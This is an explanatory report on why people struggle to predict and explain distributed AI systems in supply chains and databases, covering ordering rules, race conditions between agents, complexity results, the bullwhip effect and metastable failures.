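# Human understanding of distributed AI systems in supply chains and databases

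## What these systems are and what it means to understand them

A distributed system is a set of separate programs or machines that do one job together by sending each other messages. No single program or machine has access to the state of the whole system at once. Supply chains and large databases are distributed systems. In a supply chain, shops, warehouses, suppliers and factories send orders in one direction and goods in the other. In a large database, many machines hold the data and answer requests for it. Companies now leave many supply chain and database decisions to software, some of which uses artificial intelligence (AI). This AI software includes models that forecast demand and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as placing an order or changing a database.

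Each program, model, machine or firm in such a system is a component. Even when every component is simple and does exactly what its designers intended, the people in charge may be unable to predict or explain what the whole system does. Research on human understanding of these systems studies this problem. Supply chains and databases are also connected in practice, because a program that orders goods gets its stock figures from a database. If a figure is out of date, or another program is about to change it, the order will be wrong.

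### From a sale to a replenishment order

When a shop sells a bottle of shampoo, the till subtracts one from a stock record. At regular intervals, a replenishment program checks these records and decides how much of each product to order. The interval is called the review period, and the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods is called the lead time. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which describes ordering at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, reports typical review periods of 4 or 7 days and lead times of 5 or 7 days. With a review every 7 days and a lead time of 5 days, today's order arrives on day 5 and the next one on day 12, so the shop's current stock and today's order must together last 12 days.

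The traditional rule turns the forecast for those days, plus a reserve, into a target that the trade calls the base stock. It then orders the difference, or nothing if the difference is negative:

order = max(target − stock on hand − stock in transit, 0)

With a target of 100, 30 bottles on the shelf and 25 on a lorry, the order is 45. That order is now the supplier's demand, and the supplier's software goes through the same steps with a lead time of its own. (Swings in orders often grow on the way from the shop back to the factory, which is the bullwhip effect.)

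Even the sales figures at the start of this process are incomplete, because the till does not record customers who wanted shampoo but found the shelf empty. Alibaba estimates this missing demand from when the stock ran out.

Large retailers plan both before and after they order stock. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes this work at JD.com, another Chinese retailer, which manages over 10 million products. Staff and software collect sales data, draw up sales and stock plans, adjust purchase orders to match, watch for deviations and correct the plans.

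Unlike an ordinary supply chain, which is a chain of goods, an "AI supply chain" is the way developers build on one another's models and datasets. For example, one company trains a general model on data that others collected, a second adapts it, and a third puts the result into a product. A flaw in the first model can then reappear in everything built from it. The two kinds of chain can overlap, since competing retailers may buy ordering agents built on the same model.

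### How a database answers a request

Large services keep several copies of the same data, called replicas, on different machines. If one machine fails, the others still have the data, and the replicas can share the work of answering requests. In a common arrangement, one replica accepts every change and passes it on to the rest. This usually takes well under a second, but it takes longer when the network is slow or the machines are busy, and until it finishes the replicas differ. A replenishment program that reads from a replica that lags behind gets an old stock figure. Engineers can make the database confirm a change only once every replica has it, but then each change takes longer and one broken machine can hold up every change.

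A request for data, such as "all products with stock below 50", does not specify how to find them. A part of the database called the query optimiser compares several methods and chooses one. It could read the whole table, or use an index that lists products by stock level. The index is faster if few products match and slower if most do, so the optimiser has to estimate how many will match. A bad estimate can make a quick request very slow. Some newer optimisers use learned models to make this estimate.

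A database runs many requests at once and has to stop them from interfering with each other. Engineers can choose how strictly it does so. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists six standard levels of isolation. The stricter levels prevent more kinds of interference but usually slow the database down.

### How much of this runs without people

Companies still use conventional procedures for much of their ordering. *ORPR* (2025) describes JD.com's production system, which reviews stock periodically and uses mathematical optimisation to compute orders within targets for availability and turnover. Learned models are most common in forecasting, the step before ordering. *Supply Chain Planning 2026* (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy BCG that surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in late 2025, found that demand forecasting is the AI application companies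 most often use at scale.

Alibaba goes further and uses a neural network to set the target itself, from 190 numbers about each product. By October 2025 the network managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Xie and colleagues compared its results for April 2025 with a simulation of the older software. With the network, goods spent one to two days less in the warehouse, with no distinguishable difference in how often stock ran out. The final step is still the subtraction above, so a planner can read the network's output as a target of 400 units, for example, but cannot tell from it why the network chose that number.

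AI agents mostly advise. At JD.com, a planner can ask for next month's sales plan for the computer department, and a group of agents translates the request into database queries, writes the analysis code and assembles a plan. The company reports spending about 40% less time on weekly data processing. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes experiments that give an agent more authority. In one arrangement, the agent receives a base-stock rule's recommended order and the rule's assumptions (steady demand and on-time deliveries), and may override the recommendation.

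Microsoft and Walmart describe more advanced use of these systems than the surveys do. Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0* reports that the company's own supply chains use more than 25 AI agents and applications, with a goal of over 100 agents by the end of 2026. Allen (2026), in *Event Moment*, reports a Microsoft architect's claim that agents manage the full logistics workflow at Coca-Cola South Africa. In Chain Store Age, Walmart says it has saved more than $55 million through software in Mexico that automatically moves surplus stock to the stores that need it. Microsoft sells such agents and Walmart is praising its own operations, so their claims should be checked against the surveys.

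The survey figures are much more modest. Only 7% of BCG's respondents reported value from agentic or generative AI. Blue Yonder, which sells planning software and presumably has an interest in a higher figure, found 8% using agentic AI (SalesTechStar, *Blue Yonder Survey*). An industry report summarised by Food Logistics found 11% of organisations using it in production. The questions were not identical, but the results are close. Most managers also don't want full autonomy yet. In a January 2026 survey of 514 leaders by RELEX, another vendor, 54% preferred AI to recommend and people to decide, and 10% would trust it to decide alone (The Shelby Report, 2026). Some of these figures are about a year old and have probably risen. Still, in late September 2026, Gieger and Metzger (2026) wrote in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that most supply chains depend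 on people to pass decisions from one system to the next. Metzger heads industry AI at the software company SAP.

In databases, fixed procedures copy changes and keep requests apart, while skilled people have traditionally adjusted settings and repaired faults. Agents are starting to take on this skilled work. *Data Agents* (2026) distinguishes assistants that only suggest a setting or a rewritten query from agents with direct access, which run experiments and change settings themselves within a workflow that people designed. One research system with direct access, *AgenticDB* (2026), checks each new configuration before applying it. If the database still fails, the system repairs or reverses the change and verifies that the service has recovered. Microsoft launched commercial agents for running cloud infrastructure in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). These examples show what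 agents can do, but they are little evidence of how many companies let them do it.

### Two agents and one stock record

Suppose two agents manage the same product, and each follows the rule "if stock is below 50, order up to 100", where stock includes goods on order. The stock is 40. The first agent reads 40 and calculates that it should order 60. Before the first agent records its order, the second also reads 40 and calculates the same amount. Both orders go through. If nothing sells in the meantime, the stock ends at 160, even though both agents followed the rule.

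If the agents had acted one after the other, in either order, the second would have read 100 and ordered nothing, leaving the result at 100. Database theorists call a set of overlapping operations serialisable if its result matches that of running the operations one after the other in some order. *CoAgent* (2026) treats this as the ideal property for AI agents that share data. The result of 160 matches neither order. The fault is a race condition, which appears only when events happen in a particular order or at particular times. It fits a formal definition in *S-Bus* (2026), in which two agents read the same version of a record and both commit changes based on that version without rereading the record after the first commit.

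Race conditions are much older than AI agents, but agents make them more likely. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model reasons for seconds or minutes, while an ordinary program step takes milliseconds. Suppose two agents each check the stock once an hour, at random moments. Their decisions overlap if the second agent checks before the first has finished deciding. This happens about once in 20 years if a decision takes 10 milliseconds, and about once in 30 hours if it takes a minute.

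Databases have standard ways to handle two agents updating the same record, but each causes delays when the agents reason for a long time. The first agent can lock the record until it has finished, but the second may then wait for minutes. Alternatively, both can go ahead, and the database can reject whichever order arrives second because the record has changed since that agent read it. That agent then has to repeat its reasoning.

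### Four tests of understanding

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, define an individual's understanding as a "sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject" that supports reasoning and revision. How much is sufficient depends on the person and the purpose. They also warn that a correct answer, a feeling of confidence or a clear explanation does not by itself show that somebody understands. Something more demanding is necessary, and for systems like these there are four things a person might be able to do:

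- Predict behaviour. Before the agents run, can the person say that a stock of 40 may end at 160, and under what timing?
- Explain a past event. Given the records afterwards, can the person work back to the cause? "The second agent ordered too much" is the wrong answer. Both agents read the stock before either had recorded an order.
- Choose an intervention that works. A manager with too much shampoo might lower the threshold from 50 to 30. But when both agents read a stock of *s*, it ends at *s* + 2(100 − *s*), which is 200 − *s*. A double order at 25 leaves 175, so each surplus gets bigger. Rejecting orders based on an outdated reading does work.
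- Notice that something is wrong. Each agent's log shows a correct decision, and the only sign of trouble is a total above 100. If each agent also overwrites the expected stock with "100", even that sign is missing until the lorries arrive.

People can pass one test and fail another. An operator who gets a stuck service running again by restarting it has intervened successfully, but may have no idea why it stuck. Oversight here means that people monitor a system and can correct or stop it in time. It depends most directly on noticing and intervening, and is sometimes possible without an explanation. The same distinctions apply to AI agents. *DiagDBench* (2026) tests eight agents on 454 database cases and requires both a diagnostic report and code that repairs the fault.

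Understanding a component is different from understanding the whole system. Somebody can memorize the one-sentence ordering rule and still fail all four tests for the pair of agents. Conversely, nobody can follow the arithmetic in Alibaba's networks, which have up to billions of parameters, but a planner can predict that, for a given target, more goods in transit will mean a smaller order. Some effects exist only in the whole system. Gieger and Metzger give the example of companies whose software uses similar data and similar logic, and which could therefore all turn to the same suppliers at once, even though each company's order might look sensible to its own staff.

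In a large firm, no single person is likely to pass all four tests for the whole system, and perhaps nobody needs to. Zhu and colleagues define collective understanding as a group's capacity to find and combine the different things its members know, examine disagreements, and keep doing so as people leave and evidence changes. A document containing the answer is not enough if nobody can connect it to the problem. If separate teams run the two ordering agents, each team may be able to explain its own agent's order of 60 bottles. Whether the teams together understand the 160 depends on whether someone thinks to compare the times in the two logs.

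## Mathematical results on why simple parts can make a whole that is hard to predict

In the shampoo example, each of the two ordering agents reads the stock and then records an order, and only these steps affect the result. The two agents' steps can mix in any way, so the four steps have six possible sequences. The stock ends at 100 in the two sequences where one agent finishes both steps before the other starts, and at 160 in the four where their steps overlap.

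Anyone can check six cases on paper. But suppose three programs take five steps each. Fifteen steps have 15! arrangements (15 × 14 × 13 and so on down to 1). Each program takes its own five steps in a fixed order, and for any one program only one arrangement in 5! respects that order. The number of possible sequences, which computer scientists call interleavings, is therefore

15! / (5!)³ = 756,756

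A fourth program of the same length raises it to 11,732,745,024.

These counts don't measure how likely each sequence is. If the shampoo agents decide within milliseconds, four of the six sequences hardly ever occur. This makes the fault harder to find, because ordinary testing will probably never trigger it. A race condition can go unnoticed in working software, as one did at Amazon before its cloud outage of October 2025. Some engineers have a computer check the interleavings in advance.

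The number of joint states grows just as fast. Six components with ten possible states each have a million (10⁶) joint states. Even if each of Alibaba's million or more combinations of product and warehouse could only be in stock or out of stock, the number of joint states would have at least 301,030 digits. If no product affected any other, a planner could still manage by solving a million small problems one at a time. The difficulty starts when products share a lorry, a supplier or a record, because the planner then has to consider combinations of their states.

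### Two agents with one goal

Complexity theorists study how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the length of its description. For several decision-makers who share a goal but have different information, the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. With two agents, which here can be programs, robots or people, it consists of:

- a set of states, such as the stock in two warehouses and the goods on the road
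- a set of actions for each agent, such as ordering or waiting
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both agents' actions
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each pair of observations
- one reward for the whole system, which depends on the state and on both actions
- a number of time steps, called the horizon.

A local policy assigns an action to every history of observations an agent might have. A joint policy is one local policy for each agent. The problem is to decide whether any joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least a target *K*. A central planner with complete knowledge of the model may write both policies in advance, but once the system starts, each agent can act only on its own observations.

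Suppose two agents each observe "low" or "high" once a day and then order or wait. Over three days, each agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories, so it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible policies, and the two agents together have about 268 million. Over seven days, each agent can have 254 histories, and the number of joint policies has 153 digits.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, that no method is fast in every case, even one that avoids going through all of these. If a single agent observes the whole state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent has only a partial view, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents, the problem is complete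 for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP).

NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, roughly 2ⁿ steps for a description of length *n*. A problem is NEXP-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Mathematicians have proved that some NEXP problems have no polynomial-time method, so NEXP-complete problems have none either, whether or not P equals NP. In the worst case, finding the joint policy probably takes doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. That is about 4 billion steps at *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion at *n* = 6.

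In the proof by Bernstein and colleagues, the difficulty comes from dividing information between agents. The proof starts from the puzzle of whether square tiles can cover a huge grid so that all neighbours match, and turns it into a game. Two grid positions are chosen at random, and each of two agents learns only one of them and names a tile for it. The agents lose if they name different tiles for the same position or mismatched tiles for neighbouring ones. Since neither knows the other's position, they can be sure of not losing only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. A single agent that knew both positions could pick two tiles that fit without needing such a tiling.

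The theorem is about finding a good plan. Predicting what a given plan will do on a given day can be much easier, since somebody can run it and look. Of the four tests of understanding, the theorem bears on choosing an intervention, because a manager who asks whether any change to the agents' rules would meet a cost target is asking the Dec-POMDP question. Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't remove the difficulty in general. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) reports a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that approximating the optimum stays in the same complexity class. If the system runs indefinitely, the problem is undecidable under several standard definitions of "optimal", so no algorithm can solve every case.

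### When a vote is hard to explain

Explaining a decision can also be hard when the components never exchange a message. An ensemble is a group of models that receive the same input and vote on the answer. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles that decide by majority or weighted vote, which include random forests and boosted trees. Their theorems cover three base models:

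- decision trees, which are flow charts of questions about one input at a time
- linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold
- neural networks with ReLU units, a common type.

In these theorems, a model counts as interpretable if a computer can efficiently produce explanations of its decisions. They don't address whether a person would understand those explanations.

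Suppose an ensemble uses stock, price, season and other inputs to decide whether to reorder a product. Bassan and colleagues consider five questions about a single decision. The table gives the number of models in the ensemble at which they classify each question as computationally hard, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
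| Do these particular inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | tractable for any fixed number | 2 |
| What is the smallest set of inputs whose change could reverse it? | tractable for any fixed number | 2 |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | 1 | 5 |
| If some inputs stay fixed, in what share of cases does the decision stay the same? | tractable for any fixed number | 1 |
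| How much did one input contribute, by its Shapley value (an average over all combinations of the other inputs)? | tractable for any fixed number | 1 |

The result for two linear models is surprising because people usually consider linear models among the easiest to explain. The proof for the first two questions relies on the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given target. One linear model can test whether a total is at least the target, and another whether it is at most the target. Both outputs are "yes" only when the total equals the target, and finding such a selection can be very hard. Subset-sum is only hard when the numbers have many digits, so two models with small whole-number weights may not cause this difficulty. With enough linear models, though, the last two questions in the table stay hard even for small weights.

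For trees, the work grows roughly as *m* to the power *k*, where *m* is the number of end points in each tree and *k* is the number of trees. Three trees with 100 end points each give a million combinations, but 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰. Making the base models smaller doesn't help if there are many of them, since ensembles of constant-size models are still hard to explain. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Using fewer models doesn't help with neural networks, because all five questions are already hard for one network.

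An ensemble is much simpler than a supply chain because its members vote once, at the same moment, with the same information. If a supply chain uses a large ensemble, for example to forecast demand, the chain is hard to explain partly because the forecast is hard to explain. The chain's delays and messages add to the difficulty.

### Outcomes that only a simulation reveals

Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows every rule and the exact starting point. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

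Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles into a stable state. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find this out was to run the pattern. Conway showed that patterns of cells can form a universal computer, one that can run any program. Because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, this proves that no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle. Bedau stresses that this has nothing to do with human weakness, since even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to run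 the simulation, though it would do so faster.

The stock of 160 is not weakly emergent in this sense, because the formula 200 − *s* gives the result without a simulation. *Varieties of Emergence* uses the term more loosely, for a phenomenon that is unexpected given the low-level principles. The surplus shampoo fits that definition, at least for someone who doesn't know about race conditions. The distinction matters in practice because a manager can overcome surprise by learning the formula, but a system that has no formula must still be simulated, however much the manager learns. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain adds to Bedau's definition the requirement that the large-scale states be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full list of the parts can capture them. Most of what managers ask about, such as total stock or the number of empty shelves, is a short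 description of this kind.

A supply chain is harder to simulate than the Game of Life because it depends on outside conditions, in Bedau's sense, that nobody knows in advance, such as sales, late lorries and slow messages. A planner can still run many simulated futures and count how often each outcome occurs. Bedau does something similar with gliders, small patterns that travel across the Life grid. An observer can run Life from many random starting grids and measure how often a glider soon appears, but cannot tell beforehand whether a particular grid will produce one. Such frequencies are good enough predictions for many purposes. They are much less useful for explaining a single event, and even a complete simulation of that event may be too long and unstructured for anyone to follow.

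### Interactions beyond the next supplier

All of these results assume that somebody has the full description of the system, but in a chain of companies usually nobody does. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of arrows to represent how developers build on one another's models and datasets, and assumes that each developer knows the network only up to *m* arrows back. Interactions between components further away than that are hidden from the developer.

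Hopkins and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company adapts a general model with a dataset bought from another firm. The company does not know that the firm made this dataset partly from the data behind the general model. The finished product may be overconfident about the cases that appear in both, and the company has no reason to check for this. Hopkins and colleagues did not measure how common such interactions are.

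Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens to explanations along a chain of models owned by different companies, where each company can query only its own model and has to rely on its supplier's explanation for everything earlier. Each explanation estimates how much a small change in each input would change the output. To explain the final decision, each company multiplies its own estimates by the ones it received, so the errors multiply too. They proved that, under assumptions such as independent errors, the expected squared error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. For example, if each link doubled the expected squared error it received, four more links would multiply the original error by 16, and each link would also add error of its own.

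They also ran simulations with small neural networks, each passing its output to the next. The combined explanation differed more from the one that somebody with access to the whole chain would compute when the chain was longer and each model had more suppliers. A person who followed the combined explanation to change a decision also had to change their inputs more than necessary. Because the data were artificial and the networks tiny, the simulations show the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size in commercial products. A company could avoid the problem by querying all the earlier models itself, but that can take hundreds or thousands of paid queries for each explanation.

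### Incomprehensible in principle, or understandable level by level

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) goes much further than these theorems. It gives three main arguments that advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

In his central argument, Yampolskiy treats explanation as compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything that affected the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a model uses a hundred facts about a loan applicant, an explanation that mentions only the two most important leaves out 98 that also counted. He also points out that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory,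 while a machine can hold billions. He then compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof, so he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

The Gödel argument seems weak for explaining past events. When a program has made a decision, it did so in a finite number of steps, and the record of those steps is a derivation of the result, although it may be unreadable. The compression argument is valid, but it only shows that models without any pattern can't be shortened, and a model that predicts demand well has presumably picked up patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand the methods neural networks learn whenever the networks generalise, meaning that they work on data they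 were not trained on. The conjecture is about single networks.

Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy is also much stricter than most work requires. A one-sentence explanation of the 160 bottles leaves out almost everything the computers did, but it is enough to choose a repair. His claims are mainly about a superintelligent system acting in unrestricted domains. He accepts that narrow AI in a restricted domain can be explainable, and a program that only sets order quantities is closer to narrow AI than to superintelligence.

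Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a complex system as many parts that interact in a way that is not simple, so inferring the whole from the parts is "not a trivial matter". But Simon observes that such systems are very often hierarchies, with parts inside larger parts. To explain why, he imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces. One builds stable units of ten pieces and combines those, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If the chance of interruption is 1% each time a piece is added, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon concludes that systems with stable intermediate parts develop far more quickly than systems of the same size without them.

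Many hierarchies are also nearly decomposable, which Augier and Simon (2000) define as having much denser and faster interaction within components than between them (quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*). Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarises Simon's example of a building with insulated rooms. In the short run, each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate. An engineer predicting tomorrow's temperature in one room needs an average for the room next door, but can ignore where the warm air is inside it. Similarly, a factory planner may need only the weekly total that a warehouse orders, and a warehouse manager only the daily total from each shop, so each can understand one level without following every bottle.

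Yampolskiy and Simon can both be right, because they are talking about different systems. Which account better fits supply chains and databases depends largely on whether the connections between components are slow and weak. Goods move slowly, which fits Simon's account, but data moves fast, and Simon himself noted that telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances. Two ordering agents may belong to separate teams and appear separate on the organisation chart, but if they share a stock record, one can spoil the other's decision within milliseconds. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) makes the more general criticism that Simon never took up the later theory of complex adaptive systems and that his account is significantly incomplete without it. Even slow, aggregate connections can cause trouble if they amplify disturbances, as feedback can.

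### Worst cases and designed systems

A worst-case theorem proves that hard cases exist, but it doesn't show that a particular warehouse is one of them. Engineers can often design a system so that it isn't a hard case.

Interleavings are a good example. Suppose that in each of the three five-step programs only two steps, a read and a write, touch the shared record. The timing of the other steps then doesn't affect the result, so the number of sequences that matter falls from 756,756 to 6!/(2!)³ = 90. If the database also makes each program lock the record from its read to its write, only the order of the programs matters. A person can check all six possible orders, though, as before, programs have to wait for one another.

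Goldman and Zilberstein found a similar fall in difficulty for Dec-POMDPs. In their example, two robots have to meet but can't observe each other. The problem falls from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so, if neither robot affects the other's movements or observations and their observations together reveal the whole state. Each robot can then choose its moves using only the time and its current position, with no record of how it got there. In the seven-day example, if "low" and "high" described everything relevant about an agent's own warehouse, a policy under these conditions would need 14 entries instead of 254. If there is also a single meeting place, every move carries the same penalty and the robots exchange no information, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because each robot can plan its own best route.

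Two warehouses with separate suppliers and separate customers come close to these conditions. They no longer do if they share a supplier that can't fill every order, just as the robots' movements become dependent if both push the same obstacle from opposite sides. Letting the agents communicate can improve how well they do, but Goldman and Zilberstein found that it did not lower the worst-case difficulty of any class they examined. In their model, sending a message can carry a penalty, so the agents must also work out when a message is worth sending.

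Companies rarely look for the best possible plan. They choose a workable rule, such as ordering up to a base stock, and adjust it when the results are poor. Programmers can translate many of the hard questions about ensembles into standard logic problems, for which good solvers exist. So the theorems are probably a poor guide to how long a typical calculation takes. They are more useful for identifying features to avoid, such as shared records without locks, decisions that depend on long private histories, and votes among hundreds of models.

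An engineering team can follow this advice by redesigning its own database, but no one designs a whole supply chain, and two parts that were independent last year may now share a supplier or an AI model without either owner knowing. Bedau's problem also applies to AI agents that write and run their own programs, as JD.com's planning agents do when they analyse data. If an agent may run any program, no general method can determine in advance what it will do in every case. A company can restrict an agent to make it more predictable, but this makes it less flexible. For example, if an ordering agent may only submit one quantity per product per day, below a fixed maximum, a planner can work out the most stock it could add in a week.

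## How delay and feedback enlarge small disturbances

A cap on each order limits how much stock one agent can add in a week, but it doesn't keep orders steady along a whole supply chain. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that resellers' orders to Hewlett-Packard's printer division swung much more than customer demand did, and that orders to the company's chip division swung even more, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Computer services have a related problem, in which a stoppage of a few seconds leads to an overload that lasts for hours. Researchers have simple models of both problems in which every component follows a sensible rule.

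### Four causes of the bullwhip effect

Lee and colleagues begin with a firm for which the effect doesn't occur. It doesn't forecast from past sales, its supplier always delivers after the same lead time, placing an order costs nothing extra, and the price never changes. The best rule for this firm is to order up to a constant target, so each order equals what it has just sold. Orders then have the same variance as sales (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Dropping the four conditions one at a time gives four causes:

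- **Forecasting from recent sales.** A shop that has sold more than usual expects to go on doing so. It replaces what it sold and orders some more to raise its target.
- **Shortages.** Suppose a supplier has 100 bottles and divides them in proportion to orders. Two shops that each order 100 get 50 each, but if one orders 200, it gets 67. Both therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and the supplier sees demand that doesn't exist.
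- **Batching.** Suppose 20 shops each sell 10 bottles a day and order once every five working days. If they all order on Monday, the supplier gets orders for 1,000 bottles that day and none for the next four. If four shops order each day, it gets orders for 200 every day.
- **Price changes.** In an example by Lee and colleagues, a retailer fills its stock to 100 units when the price is low and only to 30 when it is high. Its orders vary with the price even if its customers buy steadily.

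Earlier work on why orders vary more than sales blamed the misjudgements of people playing the "beer game", a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Lee and colleagues accept that misjudgements contribute, but they prove that firms minimising their own costs also produce the effect. For example, suppose half of any deviation from average demand carries over to the following week, and a retailer knows this and orders optimally. Under their formula, the variance of its orders is 1.75 times that of its sales if goods arrive immediately, and 2.6 times if they take two weeks.

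Good software could remove the part of the bullwhip effect caused by poor judgement, but software that optimises each firm's costs separately should reproduce whatever part comes from firms acting rationally. Lee and colleagues recommend changing the arrangements between firms, for example by sharing sales data, spreading orders over the week and keeping prices steady. In a shortage, a supplier can divide its stock according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that buyers gain nothing by exaggerating their orders.

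### The size of the effect

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied how much of the growth comes from forecasting and lead times. Their book chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* gives a derivation that needs only a few steps. A shop forecasts weekly sales as the average of the last *p* weeks, and its target is *L* times that average, where *L* is the lead time in weeks. Each week it orders

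order = last week's sales + change in target

When last week's sales enter the average, the sales from *p* weeks earlier drop out. The average changes by the difference between the two, divided by *p*, and the target changes by *L* times as much. Therefore

order = (1 + L/p) × last week's sales − (L/p) × sales *p* weeks earlier

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the order is the sum of the two variances, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

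order variance / sales variance = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of two weeks and a four-week average, the ratio is 2.5. If the shop also keeps a reserve that it adjusts to its recent forecast errors, the ratio can be higher, so Chen and colleagues state the formula as a lower bound.

Suppose the shop normally sells 100 bottles a week and one week sells 120. Its average rises by 5 and its target by 10, so it orders 130. Four weeks later, the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls by 10, and the shop orders 90. If its supplier follows the same rule and sees only the shop's orders, it responds to the order for 130 by ordering 145. The next firm orders about 168 and the fourth about 201. Four weeks later, the fourth firm's order is −35, meaning it returns 35 bottles. Over 16 weeks, it orders a net 20 bottles more than usual, which matches the 20 extra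 bottles that customers bought.

Chen and colleagues multiply the ratios for several firms in a row, so four firms give a ratio of at least 2.5⁴, or about 39. Applying the ordering rule four times gives a higher ratio, about 83, because a high order tends to come four weeks before a low one, and the next firm's rule exaggerates that contrast. At that ratio, the typical swing in orders is about nine times as wide as the swing in sales.

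If every firm sees the final customers' purchases, they can all use the same forecast. The formula for one firm then applies to the whole chain, with the sum of the lead times in place of *L*. Four lead times of two weeks make eight, and the ratio is

1 + 2 × 8/4 + 2 × 8²/4² = 13

In theory, sharing information removes most but not all of the growth. The firms no longer forecast from each other's forecasts, but each still adjusts its own target and passes the adjustment on. A longer average also reduces the growth. With shared data and a 16-week average, the ratio for four firms falls from 13 to 2.5, although such a forecast would respond slowly to a real change in demand.

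These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that average demand is constant, each week's sales are independent of the last, lead times are fixed, suppliers never run out, and firms can return surplus goods for free. Chen and colleagues report simulations in which free returns made little difference, but they may matter more in long chains, where the model can produce returns as large as the 35 bottles above. Because sales are independent in the model, the shop is reacting to chance. If it knew that one good week has no bearing on the next, it would keep its target constant and there would be no bullwhip effect. Real firms don't know whether their sales are independent, and a good week is sometimes the start of a trend.

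The first equation, in which an order is sales plus the change in target, holds for any method of setting the target. With Alibaba's neural network, for example, a planner can raise last week's sales by 20 in the input and see how far the target moves. If the target rises by 10, the network amplifies that change as much as the four-week average does. So a planner can predict this part of the network's effect on suppliers without understanding how the network works inside. But the test covers only the changes the planner tries, and the network may respond differently to others.

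### An overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave a common name to failures that engineers had called retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion. In a metastable failure, an event overloads a system, and the overload sustains itself after the event ends. Bronson and colleagues write that such failures are "much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict".

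*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Suppose the programs sending the requests, called clients, wait three seconds for an answer, then resend the request once and ignore any late reply. If the service stops for one second, 700 requests queue up. When it restarts, it can handle 300 more requests a second than it receives, so it clears the queue in under three seconds and no client gives up.

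If the service stops for ten seconds, 7,000 requests arrive before it restarts, and clients send 4,900 of them again. A new request then joins a queue of 11,900 and waits about 12 seconds, so its client also gives up and sends it again. From then on, 1,400 requests arrive every second, and the service, working at full speed, answers 1,000, all too late. The queue keeps growing by 400 a second even though the fault that stopped the service has gone.

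Huang and colleagues prove that a system always recovers by itself if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. Here each request can arrive at most twice, so the limit is 1,000 / 2 = 500. At 700 the service is vulnerable, meaning it works well until a large enough disturbance occurs. Operators often accept this because spare capacity is expensive. In another example, a database can handle 300 requests a second, but a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, so the operator accepts 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

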